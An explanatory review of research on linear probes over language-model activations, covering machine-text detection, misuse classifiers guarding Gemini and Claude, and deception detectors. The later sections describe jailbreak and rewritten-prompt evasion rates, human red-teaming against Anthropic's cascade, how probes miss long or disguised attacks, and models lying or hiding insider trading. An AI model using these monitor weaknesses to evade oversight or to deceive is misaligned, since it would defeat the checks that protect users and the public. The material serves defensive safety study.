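Many detectors of machine-generated text measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because models favour likely words. Binoculars is a well-known detector of this type. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.97 on text from four domains, but 0.49 to 0.63 on four Wikipedia writing tasks, such as extending a paragraph that a person had begun.

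Quaremba and colleagues instead trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3-8B, a design that also serves to detect misuse of language models. Llama reads the text but need not have written it. At each layer, the researchers took the activations at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and reduced them from 4,096 numbers to the 100 directions with the most variation. They fitted a separate probe to each layer and combined the results as

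score = (1/L) Σ h_ℓ · v_ℓ

where L is the number of layers, h_ℓ the activations at layer ℓ and v_ℓ the direction that its probe learned, scaled to length 1.

The researchers used four benchmarks, each with four subsets. They trained a probe on 1,500 texts from one subset and tested it on that subset and the other three. The next table compares the probes' average AUROC with that of RoBERTa, a smaller pretrained language model that they fine-tuned for the task.

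| What differs between subsets | Probe, same subset | Probe, other subsets | RoBERTa, same subset | RoBERTa, other subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Language | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Generator | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Writing task | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

In the first row, the two methods perform equally well on familiar text, but the probe leads by 0.12 on new domains. Llama is much larger than RoBERTa, which may account for some of that lead.

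Quaremba and colleagues argue that the probes transfer because they find a shared direction for "machineness". At layer 16, the directions learned from subsets of one benchmark were very similar, and those from different benchmarks were moderately similar. The probes came close to their best performance with only 10 to 100 examples, and nonlinear probes did worse. These results fit a simple common signal but don't establish what it is, since fluent or formal prose could produce a similar direction. The researchers say they have not shown the direction to be universal. They also tested transfer only within each benchmark, where the subsets were collected in the same way.

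### Edited text and false accusations

People often write a text themselves and have a language model polish it. Quaremba and colleagues used probes to score 800 such texts, with editing that ranged from extremely minor to major. The more a text had been edited, the more machine-like its score, although the probes had been trained only on the labels "human" and "machine". The scores therefore have no natural gap between permitted help and machine authorship.

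The evidence on paraphrasing is weaker. The benchmark for domains contains paraphrased machine text in both its training and test sets, so the high scores show that a probe can learn to handle familiar kinds of paraphrase, but not that it can resist new ones. The researchers leave the effect of paraphrasing attacks on the representations to future work.

Their results also don't include false-positive rates, which matter most to someone accused of using AI. If the scores for human and machine text follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.97 catches about 63% of machine text when it wrongly flags 1% of human text. With an AUROC of 0.81, the probe's average on paragraph extension as a new task, it catches about 14%. Real scores may not fit this assumption, so a school or publisher would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own writers' texts, including polished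 ones.

### Frozen or trained encoders

Freezing the encoder helps most clearly when the labelled fakes come from one narrow source. When the whole network was trained on ProGAN images, it learned little beyond ProGAN's traces, while the frozen version of the same encoder kept features that also separated diffusion images from photographs. The text probes have a similar advantage on new domains and writing tasks. In both cases, the frozen representation already encoded a difference between real and generated material that held across several generators.

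The advantage disappears when a new generator's output lies so close to real material in that representation that a linear readout can barely separate the two. This may have happened to CLIP with the images circulating in 2024, while newer encoders have done better on other in-the-wild collections.

Training the encoder is more attractive when labelled examples resemble the fakes in use. Retraining raised the scores of the three audio detectors on Deepfake-Eval-2024 from near chance to around 0.9, although they still missed some fakes that contained music. A developer can compare the two approaches by training both on the same data and testing them on fakes from generators left out of training.

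## Detectors that read a language model's activations

A company that runs a language model may want to block requests for help with breaking into computers or building weapons. It can have a second language model check every conversation, but that model has to process all the text again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% more computation. A probe avoids most of this extra computation because it reads activations that the main model already computes for every token to produce its reply.

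Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare the computation needed for a probe and a separate classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

The probes for machine-generated text in the previous section had the same basic design, but they scored single documents. A misuse probe may have to find one harmful request in a million tokens of harmless code.

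### From token scores to an alarm

A language model computes a list of activations h_t for each token t, so a linear probe gives each token its own score:

s_t = w · h_t + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights w and the constant b. A **pooling rule** then combines the scores of all T tokens into one score for the input:

- **Mean pooling** takes the average, (1/T) Σ s_t.
- **Moving-average pooling** calculates m_t = αs_t + (1 − α)m_{t−1} at each token and keeps the largest m_t. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older tokens stop counting.
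- **Attention pooling** takes a weighted average, Σ a_t s_t, with weights a_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_u exp(q · h_u). Training sets q, which determines how much each token counts.
- **Maximum pooling** keeps the largest score, max s_t.

All four work while the model processes the text. For attention pooling, the system only needs to keep running totals of exp(q · h_t)s_t and exp(q · h_t) and divide the first by the second.

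Suppose a harmful request spans 100 consecutive tokens that each score +5, while every other token scores −0.5. The alarm goes off above 0. In attention pooling, q · h_t is 5 higher for the harmful tokens, so each gets e⁵ (about 148) times the weight of a harmless one. The moving average uses α = 0.5.

| Pooling rule | Prompt of 500 tokens | Prompt of 900,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.50 |
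| Attention | 4.86 | −0.41 |
| Moving average | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Maximum | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In the long prompt, the harmful request raises the mean only from −0.5 to −0.4994. Attention pooling also fails there, because the harmful tokens get 97% of the weight in the short prompt but 1.6% in the long one. A probe that learned its weights from short prompts can therefore miss the same request in a long one.

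Maximum pooling finds the request at any length but is prone to false alarms. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, and these chances are independent, the share of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens that raise an alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000 ≈ 59%

For harmless prompts of 500 tokens, the share is 0.05%.

**Rolling attention** is a compromise between attention pooling and maximum pooling. It applies attention pooling within a short window, slides the window along the text and keeps the highest result. Suppose a window has ten equally weighted tokens. If one harmless token happens to score +5 and the other nine score −0.5, the average is 0.05, while ten harmful tokens scoring +5 each average 5. Maximum pooling would give 5 in both cases.

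### Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind compared these rules on prompts that ask Gemini, Google's language model, for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

The training set had only 3,175 prompts: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 ordinary short prompts and 41 attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. The researchers designed the test sets to differ from it in ways that matter in use. The ordinary short test prompts came from a different Google product and were all about coding. The researchers made long prompts by surrounding short requests with entire codebases, and the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how a historical break-in happened.

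The probes used activations from the layer halfway through the model. All except the linear ones first passed them through a small network with two layers of 100 units. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a validation set. They also used that set to choose the alarm threshold τ:

τ* = argmin over τ of Σ wᵢ errorᵢ(τ) / Σ wᵢ

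The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. Ordinary prompts get the highest weight because they make up almost all traffic. In an earlier version of the study, missed attacks had a weight of 1. The researchers raised it because the resulting thresholds let too many attacks through.

The first table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed. The last two rows are for language models instructed to classify the prompts. AlphaEvolve is a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and here it tried about 2,500 probe designs.

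| Detector | Short | Long | Several turns | Known jailbreaks | Adaptive red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 70.48% | 47.56% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 2.95% | 14.15% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 2.40% | 43.39% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 3.33% | 35.50% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% | 5.17% | 44.78% |
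| Rolling attention (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.41% | 42.46% |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 11.28% | 27.61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 8.74% | 20.65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 10.64% | 33.87% |

The second table shows false alarms on harmless prompts and the overall weighted error.

| Detector | Short, ordinary | Long, ordinary | Short, hard | Several turns, hard | Weighted error |
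|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 7.04% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.76% | 4.70% | 3.28% | 5.35% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
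| Found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.72% | 5.37% | 6.56% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 2.21% |

Mean and attention pooling failed on long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic. The maximum probe missed almost none of them but raised alarms on 7.76% of long ordinary prompts, about 26 times its rate on short ones. If harmless tokens were independent, that would be about one false alarm per 11 million tokens. The illustrative rate of one in a million was therefore too high for this probe, but it was too low for a version with twice as many learned directions, which flagged 82.14% of the long ordinary prompts.

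Rolling attention kept both error rates low on long prompts despite training only on short ones. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources. The validation set used to choose the threshold did contain long prompts, so the comparison is not a pure test of performance on unfamiliar data.

The moving-average probe missed the fewest attacks in two of the five columns, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The figures for those conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so they are based on few examples.

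The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short hard negatives but only 0.7% of short ordinary prompts. It may therefore respond partly to the subject of computer security. The harmless prompts in training were ordinary traffic, so the subject would have been a useful shortcut for distinguishing them from harmful prompts.

Small differences between detectors in the study warrant caution. In simulated repeats of the 100 training runs, rolling attention beat both linear probes every time but beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The linear probes were also at a disadvantage because the researchers had tuned the training settings for larger probes. On a separate group of public datasets, the study's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work reached 0.944. Applying the stated weights to all nine columns gives the mean probe an error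 of about 12%, not the published 6.18%, so the published totals must combine the test sets in some other way.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

Because attacks are rare, even a false-positive rate of 0.7% is too high for refusing requests automatically. A million short prompts would raise about 7,000 false alarms. A **cascade** instead uses the probe to select prompts for a second check that uses more compute.

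The Gemini cascade has two thresholds. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower one and as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and it sends everything in between to a larger language model. If f is the share of prompts in between, the average cost per prompt is

cost = cost of probe + f × cost of larger model

Suppose a probe misclassifies 300 of 10,000 prompts, and 200 of these errors are among the 800 prompts with uncertain scores. If a larger model rechecks those 800 and misclassifies 60, the total falls to 160 errors, using about 8% of the compute needed to run the larger model on every prompt. If the larger model alone would make 200 errors on the full set, this cascade is more accurate than either model alone, which is possible only if the two make different mistakes.

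The Gemini researchers observed such a gain when they combined their probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though sending Flash more than the optimal share of prompts raised the error again. The share sent to Flash was small; the researchers give it as about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro.

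The size of the gain is uncertain. The probe's error bars show how much its result might change with another 100 training runs, while Flash's show the effect of a limited test set. The error bars for most cascade settings overlap, so the study is stronger evidence for using a cascade to save money than for any particular ranking of cascades.

### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The probes read the activations of a model from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet family, and the training data consisted of about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmless. The test set included around 4,000 altered harmful questions, 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to get past other classifiers, and harmless prompts, some of which sounded dangerous.

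The moving average uses α = 0.5 and converts each token's score to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging, so one extreme token can raise the average by at most 0.5. A third design, the suffix probe, ends the prompt with a question asking whether the prompt is harmful and uses only the activations at the last token.

| Classifier | Approximate added cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the smallest separate model (0.6% added cost) |
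| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between separate models with 2% and 9% added cost |
| Suffix probe | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Close to a separate model with 25% added cost |

The costs are partly illustrative because Anthropic does not publish the details of its large models. Performance is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, restricted to false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, with extra weight on the lowest. This restriction is used because ordinary AUROC mostly reflects false-positive rates too high for any company to accept. Using the moving-average probe in a cascade with the full-size classifier cut costs more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

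In the later study, which focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues scored the model's reply along with the prompt so the system could stop a harmful answer while the model was still writing it. Their probe used activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and they averaged its scores over 16-token windows during training.

The labels apply to whole conversations, which creates a difficulty. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless question, after which only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probability of harm at the shared beginning towards 0.5. To avoid this, the researchers weighted the loss at each token by the probe's own averaged score z_t:

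loss = Σ_t w_t L(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

Here L is the usual loss for one prediction and σ turns a score into a probability. If the score is −3 at the harmless beginning of a conversation and +3 at the harmful end, a token at the end counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much as one at the beginning. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless while adding almost nothing to the loss. In a conversation that stays harmless, a mistaken score of +3 gets the same large weight, so training penalises false alarms heavily.

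The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information. With thresholds set for a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Using fewer layers, or leaving out the averaging or the weighted loss, made the probe worse.

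The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers. It may have learned to recognise technical chemistry and biology in addition to harmful intent, and the Gemini probe may similarly have responded to the subject of security. Averaging the scores of the two kinds of classifier worked better than using either alone because they made partly different errors.

Anthropic's final system is a cascade guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both scores:

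final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. The table compares the system with three others that don't use a probe.

| System | Relative added cost | Serious failures per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
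|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and reply | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the older system. This agrees with the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

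The probe contributed less to the reduction in refusals. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for its first published classifiers, but the researchers' own version of the previous generation already had a rate of only 0.073%. Both intermediate systems without a probe had lower refusal rates than the final system.

### Known attacks and adaptive opponents

Changes in the length, subject or source of prompts are natural shifts, and the results on long prompts show that a suitable pooling rule can handle changes in length. Results on attacks need more careful reading because most come from tests on fixed collections of attacks rather than on attacks adapted to the detector.

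The "known jailbreaks" in the Gemini study are public methods for getting around a model's refusals, applied mechanically to the test requests. The selected probe missed only 2.41% of these, but it missed 42.46% of the 431 prompts in the adaptive red-teaming set, in which a language model had rewritten each harmful request to make it harder to recognise. These prompts are short, so better pooling can't solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of them, so the weakness is not limited to probes.

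Despite its name, this set gives the attacker little chance to adapt. Each request was rewritten only once, because in early trials an attacker that saw the results of its previous attempts did no better than one that started afresh each time. Real attackers can keep trying. If every rewrite had an independent 42.46% chance of getting through, three attempts would succeed 81% of the time. Some requests are probably easier to hide than others, so the true three-attempt rate may be lower, but a single-attempt rate still understates the risk.

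Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks. The prompts they used came from people who had been attacking other models and did not know about the probes. An opponent who controls a model's input can also influence its activations, so using activations instead of text does not make a detector secure. The researchers warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model that the opponent is trying to manipulate. In a cascade, an input that the first stage classifies with enough confidence never reaches the stronger second stage.

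Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system directly, making about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours, they found the only serious failure, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. They found no attack that worked on all eight questions.

One success is too few to establish that the final system is more secure than the others. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 successes on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, that would happen about half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although testers learn from earlier ones. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The reward programme's testers found no attacks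 that worked on every question against the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did.

The human tests evaluated the probe and the second classifier together. They are good evidence that a probe that uses little compute can be part of a system that withstands sustained attack, but neither Anthropic study tested the probe alone against people trying to evade it.

### Probes for deception

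Other probes are meant to detect misconduct by the model itself, such as deliberately false statements. In a common design, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues presented in 2025, the model processes the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, and a linear probe is trained to distinguish the two sets of activations. In the original tests, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tasks such as detecting when a model concealed insider trading.

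A probe meant to detect deception may learn something else. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models to questions with a clear yes or no answer. Each model answered once as a helpful assistant and once in a role whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant. This definition is broad, since a model playing a flat-earther at a user's request isn't deceiving that user.

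In the first test, every true answer followed the assistant instruction and every false answer followed a role instruction, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising the instruction. In the second test, true and false answers both followed the same role instruction, so the instruction no longer predicted the label.

A third test paired a correct answer that violated an instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. For example, the instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

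| Training data for the probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Correct answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The researchers' new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

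The first two probes fell below 0.5 when the instruction stayed the same, so they tended to rank false answers as more truthful. In the third test, all four older probes gave higher truth scores to wrong answers that followed the instruction. They had apparently learned to use following the instruction as a sign of truth, because the two usually occurred together in their training data.

Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because the probe trained on replies in the same context scored lowest in the third test but lost almost nothing in the second, where the true answers also went against the instruction. The researchers tested two other possible shortcuts, the probability the model gives to an answer and agreement with the beliefs of its current role. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of these tests almost perfectly but still scored 0.171 when both answers followed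 the same role instruction, so some other shortcut must be involved.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts and on questions that came with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Its perfect score in the third test is therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on the role-play answers is better evidence, because its training data contained no such roles. They warn that it might still fail because of shortcuts they haven't identified. They also tested only single questions, whereas models often drift into a role over a long conversation.

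Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. They found that the wording of the honest and deceptive training instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. With the original instructions, the average AUROC on ten deception datasets was 0.689. It was 0.374 on one dataset, where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it had stated correctly elsewhere.

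When the researchers chose the best of their instructions separately for each dataset, the average rose to 0.797. This figure is optimistic because they used the test results to make the choice. The best single probe, selected on separate data, reached only 0.721. The researchers conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception to detect and train a probe for it.

Probes trained on part of each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so a linear probe could separate honest from deceptive answers using the activations. Similarly, probes for answer correctness that were trained on one task failed on another, although the information was still recoverable. But a near-perfect score within one dataset may also come from a shortcut specific to that dataset, as the role-play experiment shows.

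Deception probes also raise false alarms on honest text. *Position* (2026) found that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes often flagged harmless material that looks deceptive, such as sarcasm and recited false statements. None of these deception experiments included an opponent trying to evade the probe, so the results concern only natural shifts and unintended shortcuts.
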